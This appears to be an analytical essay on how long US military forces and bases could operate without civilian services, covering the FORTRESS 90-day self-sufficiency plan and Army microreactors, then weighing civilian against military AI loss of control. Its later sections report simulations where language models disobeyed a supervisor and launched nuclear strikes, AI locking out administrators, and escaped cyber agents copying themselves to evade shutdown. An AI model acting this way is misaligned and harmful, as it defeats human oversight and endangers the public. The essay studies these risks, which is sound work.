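Ballistic-missile submarines could operate for months without civilian services, and a warship already at sea could operate for a week or more. Most large American bases store only enough diesel for a few days. A Pentagon plan called FORTRESS would raise that to 90 days, but nobody has said publicly what it will cost or when the bases will be ready. The forces that could last longest without civilian support are mostly nuclear. A large conventional army would need civilian help from its first day of deployment.

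### How long each force could last alone

The figures below are mostly planning assumptions or design goals, so a real war could shorten them.

| Force | Time without resupply | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic-missile submarine | Two to three months on a normal patrol, over six at the extreme | Food, worn parts and tired crews |
| Marine landing force | 15 to 60 days, depending on its size | Fuel and ammunition |
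| Destroyer | About nine days at 20 knots | Fuel |
| Large domestic base | Two to seven days | Diesel, or generators that break down |
| Army brigade in the field | About three days | Fuel and ammunition |
| Airborne command post | 12 hours, or up to a week with refuelling in the air | Fuel, then engine oil and crews |
| Missile silos and launch centres | No official public figure | Generator fuel, cooling and relief crews |

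The US Navy's Ohio-class missile submarines spend an average of 77 days at sea, followed by 35 in port. The reactor runs for years on one load of fuel, and the submarine makes its own air and fresh water, so food usually limits how long it can stay out. British missile submarines have recently stayed out for more than six months. An American crew needs an order to launch, and the order can come from a shore transmitter or from an aircraft trailing a long antenna. A British submarine also carries a sealed letter from the prime minister in case no orders can arrive. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, before opening the letter the captain checks whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The captain would also make other checks, so a fault at the BBC alone would not be enough reason to open it.

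The US Air Force's 400 Minuteman III missiles normally use commercial electricity, with generators and batteries as backup. Buried military cables connect them to underground launch centres, each staffed by two officers. The Air Force does not seem to publish how long the sites' fuel would last. Military-owned systems can also fail, as in October 2010, when a computer fault at one launch centre in Wyoming cut normal communication with 50 missiles for about 45 minutes. The Air Force said it could still have launched them by remote command from an aircraft.

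The president could command from one of four E-4B aircraft, which are modified Boeing 747s. An E-4B can fly for 12 hours on its own fuel. It was designed to stay up for a week with refuelling, but its longest known test flight lasted about 35 hours. The tankers that refuel it need working airfields. A single local event can also disable much of the fleet, as in 2017, when a tornado in Nebraska put two of the four aircraft out of service.

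An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer can sail about 4,400 nautical miles at 20 knots on one load of fuel, which takes just over nine days. Supply ships can keep it at sea much longer by refueling it, but they have to load at a port. The destroyer also normally returns to port to reload its main missile launchers.

Army units bring their own generators, which burn the same fuel as many of their vehicles. A brigade that runs short of fuel therefore has to choose between driving and keeping its radios and computers on.

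Some units operate entirely from their home bases. The Space Review's *America’s most exposed power projection platforms* points out that the Space Force carries out most of its missions from fixed sites. Troops abroad with a month of food and ammunition could still lose a satellite service if a control centre in Colorado ran out of diesel after a week.

### How hardening works

A hardened military system is built to keep working through attack and the loss of outside power and communications. One threat is the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, which can drive damaging currents through wires and electronics. MIL-STD-188-125 is the Pentagon's standard for protecting important command and communications sites on the ground against this pulse.

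Builders first enclose the essential equipment in a welded metal shield. The standard requires the shield to weaken signals over much of the radio spectrum by at least 80 decibels, a factor of 10,000 in electric field strength. A pulse of 50,000 volts per metre outside would fall to five volts per metre inside.

Every opening in the shield needs its own protection. Filters and surge arresters stop the pulse from following a power cable indoors. Air passes through bundles of narrow metal tubes that block radio waves, and doors have seals that conduct electricity. The site also needs protected generators to carry out its mission without commercial power.

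Engineers test the protection by injecting pulses into the cables and measuring what gets through. They have to keep testing for as long as the site is in use, because a corroded door seal or one new unfiltered cable can ruin the protection.

Separate communications and human decisions protect against malicious software, which can get past a metal shield through an approved connection. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* describes two layers of nuclear communications, one for daily use and crises and a smaller one meant to survive a nuclear attack. If civilian telephone and data networks failed, leaders might find it harder to confer, but they should still be able to send a launch order. A Minuteman crew checks an order against sealed codes, and both officers must then act together to launch. An out-of-control AI system at a utility could cut a missile site's grid power, but it would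 have no obvious way to send a valid order.

### Doubts about the upkeep

Public reviews give some reason to doubt that the military has always maintained this protection. In 2004 a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse concluded that the Pentagon had become less disciplined about protecting its forces after the Cold War. In 2014 the New York Times reported that Pentagon studies had found some ageing blast doors at missile sites that would not seal. Maintenance crews at the three missile bases had also been sharing a single wrench for attaching warheads and shipping it between bases by FedEx. The missiles' upkeep therefore depended on a civilian carrier, although launching them did not.

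In a 2013 study of the cyber threat, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. It recommended protecting the nuclear forces first, then separating enough conventional forces from ordinary networks that the country would also have a non-nuclear way to respond.

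These findings are more than ten years old, and the Pentagon has since spent heavily on its nuclear forces. It also keeps most test results secret, so outsiders know much more about how hardened sites are supposed to work than about their current condition.

### FORTRESS and the 90-day goal

Hegseth announced FORTRESS on 30 September 2026. The name stands for Federal Operations for Resilience, Troop Resources, Energy, Supply, and Survivability. He said every major military installation in America would generate its own power, so that if an enemy took down the grid "our bases stay lit", according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon memo outlines plan to operationalize new ‘FORTRESS America’ program office*. A second memo, dated 6 October, describes the plan's five pillars:

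- Energy independence means generators and microgrids that can supply critical bases without interruption.
- Supply-chain resilience means domestic and allied suppliers, with fewer cases in which one failure stops production.
- The strategic defense reserve would hold stockpiles for a long war.
- Installation hardening and cyber resilience covers physical protection, industrial control systems and command networks.
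- Space and spectrum resilience covers satellite links, navigation and protection against jamming.

The 90-day figure is less well documented than the pillars. *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026) attributes it to Hegseth's memo in one place and to a Fox News report in another. Under the standard, a base would need enough electricity, fuel, water and communications to operate for at least 90 days without outside support. The standard covers major facilities in the continental United States, so it excludes Guam and Hawaii, as does the law on defence-critical electricity.

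Hegseth gave officials until 30 October to set up an office for the FORTRESS programme. The Defense News' *Pentagon Launches FORTRESS Initiative to Make Major U.S. Bases Self-Sufficient* reports that the bases themselves have no public deadline and that the Pentagon was still assessing the needs of about 500 installations in mid-October. Cook writes that the cost is unclear and that a senior official expects parts of the plan to take years. In *Reshaping Defense*, a review for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Cancian (2026) expects all of Hegseth's recent initiatives to face a long process. The centre called some of the FORTRESS goals "extremely ambitious".

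Suppose a base needs 10 megawatts for its critical missions and its generators produce 14 kilowatt-hours from a gallon of diesel. It would burn about 17,000 gallons a day, or 1.5 million gallons in 90 days. At 8,000 gallons a load, that is more than 190 tanker truckloads.

The generators would also have to last. Marqusee and colleagues estimated that a well-maintained generator has an 80 percent chance of running for two weeks. If the failure rate stayed the same and nobody repaired the generator, its chance of running for 90 days would be about 24 percent. A base that must power itself for 90 days therefore needs spare generators, parts and mechanics as well as fuel, or a different source of power.

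The Pentagon wants its own supply to reduce its dependence on civilian infrastructure. In a document released under the Freedom of Information Act, the Department of Defense writes that it depends on energy infrastructure it does not own and has limited money and authority to improve. *Pentagon's FORTRESS plan will ensure military bases can survive 90 days* (Posobiec, 2026) quotes Sean Parnell, the Pentagon spokesman who helped start FORTRESS, calling reliance on civilian municipal infrastructure "an intolerable risk".

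FORTRESS would still rely on civilian industry, because it includes a network of commercial factories that could switch to military production in a crisis. Those factories would need electricity, software and deliveries. Finland instead keeps emergency stocks for the whole country, and aims to hold enough imported fuel for about five months of normal use. That approach also keeps ports and railways running, but it would cost far more in a country the size of the United States.

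### The Army's microreactors

Diesel is a poor fuel for a 90-day outage because a base burns so much of it. The Army hopes to replace some of its generators with small nuclear reactors, which can run for years without refuelling. Its reactor programme, Janus, began in 2025, a year before FORTRESS, and is separate from it (Skinner, 2026, *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages*).

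In August 2026 the Army chose a company for each of the first five bases.

| Base | Company |
|---|---|
| Fort Bragg, North Carolina | Antares Nuclear |
| Fort Campbell, Kentucky | BWX Technologies |
| Fort Hood, Texas | General Atomics Electromagnetic Systems |
| Fort Benning, Georgia | Radiant Industries |
| Fort Drum, New York | Westinghouse Government Services |

The Army could pay the companies up to $2.2 billion in total over five years if they meet its milestones, according to ABC News' *Army plans to build nuclear microreactors at five bases* (2026). It expects them to build more than 20 reactors. A presidential order requires the first advanced reactor at a domestic base to start operating by 30 September 2028, which looks optimistic because no microreactor supplies the American commercial grid today. The Army has not said publicly when all five bases will have theirs. Jeff Waksman,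 the Army official in charge, said the Army picked five companies in case one or more fail.

The bases will stay connected to the grid, and the reactors will meet only part of their demand. Each reactor will produce between 1 and 20 megawatts, depending on the design. Three one-megawatt reactors would supply 3 megawatts of the 10-megawatt critical load in the earlier example, and 2 megawatts while one was down for maintenance. That base would still need its diesel generators. Fort Stewart, where the brigade bound for Germany starts its journey, is not on the list.

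Critics object first to the cost. If the full $2.2 billion paid for 20 reactors, the federal share would be $110 million each, and the Army expects companies to invest billions more. Diesel generators are much cheaper to buy. The reactors compare better if they also supply electricity every day, since backup generators mostly sit idle, but nobody knows yet what that electricity will cost.

Fuel may be a bigger obstacle. Several of the companies' designs use uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, compared with about 5 percent in ordinary power stations. For years Russia was the only commercial supplier. By the middle of 2025, the one American plant making this fuel had delivered about 900 kilograms in all. Once fueled, a reactor could run for years even if the supply chain broke, but a fuel shortage could delay the first reactors.

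The third objection is safety. ABC News reports that the Army will license the reactors itself, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial ones. That may save time, but the Army is also the customer and has a deadline. Waksman said that the reactors are small, that they will shut down safely if something fails, and that the Army is arranging for the Energy Department to take away the waste. This argument is reasonable for public safety, but a reactor that shuts down in a blackout stops supplying the base when the base needs it.

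The companies will build, own and operate the reactors, so the Army will replace some of its dependence on utilities with dependence on reactor companies. If a company went bankrupt or lost control of its operating software, soldiers might not have the training or the legal right to take over. Flint, a local electric cooperative, distributes the power at Fort Benning, so electricity from Radiant's reactors would probably still travel over Flint's lines.

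Relying on reactor companies instead of the grid may still be a good trade, because a reactor on the base does not need a distant power station or daily fuel deliveries. With five companies supplying the first five bases, one company's failure should affect only one of them. That protection will weaken if the Army later buys most of its reactors from one company, because a faulty update to shared control software could then stop reactors at many bases in the same week. The Army could reduce the risk by requiring manual controls on site, training its own operators and refusing remote commands.

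### Are armed forces built to fight without civilian support?

The strongest objection to the idea that a civilian AI failure could disable a military is that armed forces expect to lose civilian services in a war. They buy generators, store fuel, train on radios and practise with paper maps. A failure at an electric cooperative in Georgia may seem irrelevant to a submarine that can hide for 77 days.

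The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would mostly survive the loss of civilian infrastructure. Submarines at sea already have their missiles, power and crews, and launching takes hours at most. The president could order retaliation before anyone repaired the grid, so an enemy could not count on a civilian blackout to protect it from a nuclear response. Long outages could weaken the force later, because submarines eventually need food, repairs and a port.

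Units already deployed could also keep working without civilian infrastructure at home, but only while their supplies last. A power cut in California would not affect a destroyer in the Pacific until the ship needed fuel or missiles from there. A brigade in Poland with a month of supplies nearby could fight through a short failure at home. Forces that depend on a satellite link or on drone crews in the United States could be affected within minutes.

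Without civilian infrastructure, a military could not move a large force and supply it for months. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States and its allies spent more than five months building up their forces before the air war began. No comparable force could carry five months of supplies with it. The Reserve Forces Policy Board, which advises the defense secretary, calls power from the grid essential for projecting force. The Department of Defense's *DOD Support to National Security Memorandum 22* also lists civilian energy, communications, transport and water among the services the Pentagon relies on to operate.

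Even a completed FORTRESS would leave most of this dependence on civilian infrastructure in place. Fort Stewart could have 90 days of electricity and still be unable to send a tank to Germany if CSX's trains were not running. The brigade would also need civilian sailors and, for most of its later supplies, commercial ships.

Overseas stocks let a force keep fighting when shipments stop, but perhaps for less time than expected. Suppose a force in Europe has enough ammunition for 30 days at the planned rate of use but fires twice as much, so the stock lasts 15 days. Suppose also that a software failure stops American ports for the first ten days of the war, which is less time than Maersk needed to recover from NotPetya. If loading, crossing the Atlantic and unloading take another ten days, the first new ammunition arrives on day 20. The force would have working guns but no ammunition for five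 days.

U.S. nuclear forces cannot make up for that. They deter an attack on the United States much better than a limited invasion of an ally, because few opponents would expect a president to start a nuclear war because ammunition shipments were delayed.

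## Is civilian or military deployment the more dangerous place to lose control of AI?

Neither civilian nor military deployment is clearly more dangerous. A runaway military AI system could kill people quickly and in secret, while civilian AI runs in far more places and often under weaker checks. The two are also connected, because armed forces depend on civilian services and a military cyber weapon could escape into civilian networks. That connection makes them harder to rank, but it does not show that either kind of failure is more likely or worse.

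### Military deployment: lethal force, speed and secrecy

The people who worry most about military AI seldom compare it directly with civilian AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the speed, autonomy and possible unpredictability of military AI create new ways for a conflict to escalate. They also think current safety methods cannot guarantee that leading models will behave reliably in military use.

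Part of their evidence comes from simulations in which language models played national leaders or commanders. In a 2024 experiment, all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Researchers had made a nuclear option available in these simulations, and the models are now well out of date. The results show that a model can escalate without instructions, but not that any armed force would allow it to.

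Secrecy makes the problem harder for outsiders to check. Inspectors enforcing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could measure neutron radiation to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI.

Chin and colleagues call wars possibly one of the most critical actions humanity can take. They warn that armed forces may bring AI into war because of threats that AI sellers have exaggerated, and so end up "handing over the keys to the city". Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that war itself may also make loss of control more likely. An army under pressure may skip safety work, give AI the jobs of missing staff, and struggle to tell a malfunction from enemy action. They call this the most speculative part of their paper and accept that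 commanders' preference for predictable weapons could instead make loss of control less likely.

The strongest reason for doubt is that physical weapons need resupply. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that a rogue drone or tank still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and can do only limited damage before it runs out. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. The dependence that exposes an army to civilian failures therefore also limits what its own runaway machines could do. A base with 90 days of its own fuel would be harder for an enemy to disable by cutting off supplies, but it would also be harder to stop the base's own AI that way.

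### Civilian deployment: scale and weaker safeguards

Somani and colleagues expect the danger to grow as AI becomes part of essential services, because one critical failure could disrupt several of them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence over decisions and over social and economic life. This could happen in many more places in civilian life than in armed forces.

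Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) gives the fullest reason to expect frequent civilian failures. It builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that each quickly affects the next, trouble spreads before staff have time to understand it. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to systems that are already complex and tightly coupled.

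Companies' safeguards seem to lag behind their use of AI agents. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five reported having a mature way of governing them. The companies were assessing themselves, so the true share with mature governance may be lower.

Jackson's argument is stronger on how often incidents happen than on how severe they are. The incidents it covers cost millions to billions of dollars, and their harm is mainly cumulative. It is also unclear whether armed forces have better safeguards, since the Air Force seems to have missed the Cloud One breach for months.

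### Two scenarios each

The literature on loss of control does not show that either civilian or military deployment is more dangerous. Stix and colleagues looked for published scenarios concrete enough to put a price on and found two in critical infrastructure and two in the military.

| Setting | Scenario | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Large electricity blackouts that begin in the United States | Kalra and Boudreaux |
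| Infrastructure | An AI system locks administrators out, and failures spread across critical sectors | Kalra and Boudreaux |
| Military | An AI system takes on military coordination | Kalra and Boudreaux |
| Military | AI systems gain a role in the armed forces during a race between the United States and China | Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* |

The tie is weak evidence about the real dangers. Three of the four scenarios come from one publication, so the count mostly reflects what two people chose to write about. *AI 2027* is also an odd example of a purely military failure, because a private company builds the AI that the armed forces later adopt.

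Stix and colleagues call both settings high-stakes because a malfunction there would do more harm and leave less time to respond than elsewhere. They do not claim that a malfunction is more likely there. They consider what the AI system does as well as who owns it. A model that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps choose targets, and probably less dangerous than one that operates a city's circuit breakers.

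### One setting runs on the other

A third view is that the two settings are too entangled to rank. Nobody seems to have defended it in those words, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes close. It describes people losing control because armed forces and companies both come to depend on automation through small decisions that each save time or money. Eventually a country could not remove AI from its economy without risking collapse, or from its armed forces without endangering its security.

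*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) finds the same overlap today, with armed forces using commercial clouds, publicly available models and civilian researchers. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and nobody has settled how that rule applies to a data centre or model that serves both civilians and the military. When Iran struck Amazon's data centres, it cited the company's support for the US military. A hospital can therefore be in danger because it rents computing in the same building as a military customer.

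The argument from dependence makes this view more precise:

1. A large military force needs civilian services to deploy and keep fighting.
2. AI systems have, or will soon have, enough authority to stop those services.
3. People could lose control of those AI systems.
4. The failure could reach enough services, for long enough, to outlast the fallbacks.
5. Losing control of civilian AI could therefore disable a large military force.
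6. Nobody can therefore rank civilian and military deployment separately.

The need for civilian services is the best supported of these claims, at least for a large army fighting overseas.

The claim about authority is only partly true today. Cloud companies have let AI agents change live systems, but grid operators mostly use AI for advice. *SoK* recommends keeping AI in an advisory role for dangerous or irreversible actions, by making its authority limited, visible and reversible. If utilities and ports followed that advice, the argument would fail for two of the services that a deploying brigade needs most. But they may not follow it, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects commercial incentives, strategic pressure and the hope that moving early will bring a lasting advantage to influence how companies use AI in critical infrastructure.

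Specialists have lost control of AI agents during tests that involved hacking exercises. There is no public case of this at a utility, port or shipping line, and those companies mostly give AI narrower tasks than the ones in those exercises.

The claim about breadth and duration is the weakest. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that would stop an AI-assisted attack from causing a $100 billion blackout, but the attackers would have to damage critical equipment, or start a cascade of failures and then keep the power off while crews tried to restore it. An accidental fault would have to do much the same without anyone directing it. However, a fault could stop one brigade without blacking out a third of the country.

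Suppose a brigade's route depends on six civilian facilities, and a fault disables 5 percent of such facilities at random. The chance that it hits at least one of the six is about 26 percent. But if an army has ten such routes that fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is less than one in 500,000. An accident could easily delay a brigade, but it is unlikely to stop an army unless the facilities share a weakness.

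### Five services and one shared fault

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose a force relies on five civilian services: electricity, cloud computing, a port, a shipping line and software maintenance. Each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month.

If the five services fail independently, each with a 1 percent chance in the month, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. The chance that all five fail is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But a shared fault, such as a bad update to an AI model that all five companies use, could stop every service at once. If that has a 0.5 percent chance of happening, the chance of losing all five rises to about 0.5 percent, 50 million times higher.

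| Monthly figures | Independent failures | Shared fault added | Shared fault, but each service still fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one service fails | 4.9% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| All five fail | One in ten billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average number of services lost | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 |

In the last column, the shared fault replaces about half of each service's own failures, so no service is less reliable than before, and the force has fewer months with any failure. A planner who looked at each company's record separately would see no change, although the chance of losing every service at once had risen from negligible to about 6 percent a year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the general rule that average losses add up the same way whether or not the failures are connected, but the connections can change the chance of several severe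 losses at once.

They also distinguish a fault that services share from a failure that spreads between them, and warn that services failing together does not prove that one brought down another. The two problems need different repairs. If the port stopped because its cloud provider did, the port needs a way to work without the cloud. If both stopped because they run the same faulty model, cutting the connection between them won't help, and each needs backup software that doesn't use that model.

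Nobody has measured how often a shared AI fault would stop five such services, and 0.5 percent a month may be far too high. But shared faults on this scale do happen, as when CrowdStrike's faulty file stopped organisations that had little else in common.

### From military networks into civilian ones

Failures can also spread from the military to civilians. Dubber and Lazar worry about military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out computer attacks without human direction. They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services is a good way to coerce an opponent. An agent that escaped during an operation, or from the laboratory developing it, would already have the skills to attack infrastructure.

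An escaped agent would not need the fuel and ammunition that a tank does. It could copy itself to other computers or spread parts of its model across many machines, so seizing one data centre would not stop it. Defenders would have to find every copy and every part, and might never be sure they had found them all.

In 2025 Dubber and Lazar had no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They argued that AI tools could already handle most stages of an attack, from finding targets to keeping hidden access, but were weakest at deciding on their own what to do at the end. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which suggests that this gap has narrowed.

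Dubber and Lazar dispute the objection that such an agent would be too fragile to survive unsupervised. They argue that computer networks are easier to understand than a battlefield, because data arrives in standard formats with labels. The 2017 malware programs WannaCry and NotPetya were only a few hundred kilobytes each and could not adapt, but together they caused more than $14 billion of damage.

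Another objection is that AI models are so large that defenders would notice copies being moved. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks before anyone noticed. That answers only part of the objection, because a stolen model has to keep running after the theft, and defenders could notice it using scarce chips that somebody is paying for. Dubber and Lazar concede that splitting a model between distant machines would slow it down, but they consider this an engineering problem that a state could solve within a few years.

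They doubt that a treaty banning these agents would work, since a state cannot prove which agents it has without revealing the software flaws it relies on, and code is harder to contain than uranium. They prefer better detection, separate networks for separate services, and manual controls.

An escaped military weapon could disable civilian companies and, through them, an army. Most of this has already happened with ordinary malware. NotPetya, apparently a Russian military weapon, stopped the computers of Maersk, a company that US sealift partly relies on.

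Dubber and Lazar also describe a "cyber dead hand", an automatic system that would retaliate if an attack destroyed a country's leadership or cut the country off from the internet. Such a system might appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. If a state built one, an accidental network failure at a civilian telecommunications company could register as an attack and set off a military response that no person had ordered.

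### Does the connection settle the ranking?

Dependence adds to the harm of a civilian failure, and the possibility of escape adds to the harm of a military one. Let C be the harm that a runaway civilian AI system does to civilians, M the harm from a runaway military one, and D the harm from having a disabled army. Let q be the chance that a civilian failure disables the army, and r the chance that a military failure spreads to civilians. Then

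Harm of a civilian failure = C + q × D

Harm of a military failure = M + r × C

With invented values of C = 40, M = 100, D = 20, q = 0.1 and r = 0.2, a civilian failure does 42 units of harm and a military one does 108. Military deployment is the greater danger if civilian failures are twice as likely as military ones, but civilian deployment is the greater danger if they are three times as likely. Both results would be the same if q and r were zero, so in this example the connections hardly matter and the relative likelihood of failure determines the ranking.

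The last step of the dependence argument therefore goes too far. Civilian and military deployment could in principle be ranked by danger, but this would require estimates of how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, and dependence provides neither. The connections would matter more if D were very large.

### How much harm does a disabled army do?

An army whose weapons are out of control seems more worrying than one that cannot move, because an army that cannot move kills nobody. The usual reply is that weakness invites attack. Fujimoto and Benz describe deterrence as persuading a possible attacker that it will lose more than it gains by attacking. If an army is stuck at home, an attacker has less to lose by attacking one of its allies.

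That reply is weaker for short failures. An attacker would have to learn that the army was disabled, believe that it would stay disabled, and have its own forces ready. A country that needs weeks to assemble an invasion could not exploit a ten-day outage it had not expected, so the danger is greatest in a crisis, when an attacker may already have mobilised. Even then, a nuclear power's allies would be more exposed than the country itself.

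If rivals use the same software, or if a runaway AI spreads across borders, their armed forces may fail too. That could calm a crisis, because neither side could attack. It could also frighten both governments, because neither would know whether the other was as weak. Armed forces hide their failures, so a general whose bases had lost power might assume that the enemy's had not, and suspect the enemy of causing the blackout. Smith and colleagues found that participants in RAND's exercises wanted to work with China once they knew that a rogue AI was attacking everyone. Shared damage is therefore more likely to calm rivals if they can talk to each other and prove what has happened to them.

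Rivals would also recover at different speeds. Jackson argues that countries that withstand AI accidents better could gain a lasting advantage, even over those that develop the most advanced AI first. The argument is mainly about economic competition, but it also applies to armies. If one army recovered in ten days and its rival in thirty, the faster army would have twenty days in which the rival could not respond. The slower side might foresee this and use nuclear threats to protect itself.

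A disabled army also cannot help civilians recover. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which people can regain control at extreme cost from those in which they cannot regain it at all. Losing the army's aircraft, engineers and radios would make it harder to regain control in the first kind, and in a very bad case might make it impossible. For most failures the effect is probably smaller, because the people who repair substations and rebuild servers work for companies. An army helps them mainly by moving fuel, spare parts and crews when roads and telephones have failed. It needs working trucks and radios to do that, and it may be competing for diesel with the towns it is helping.
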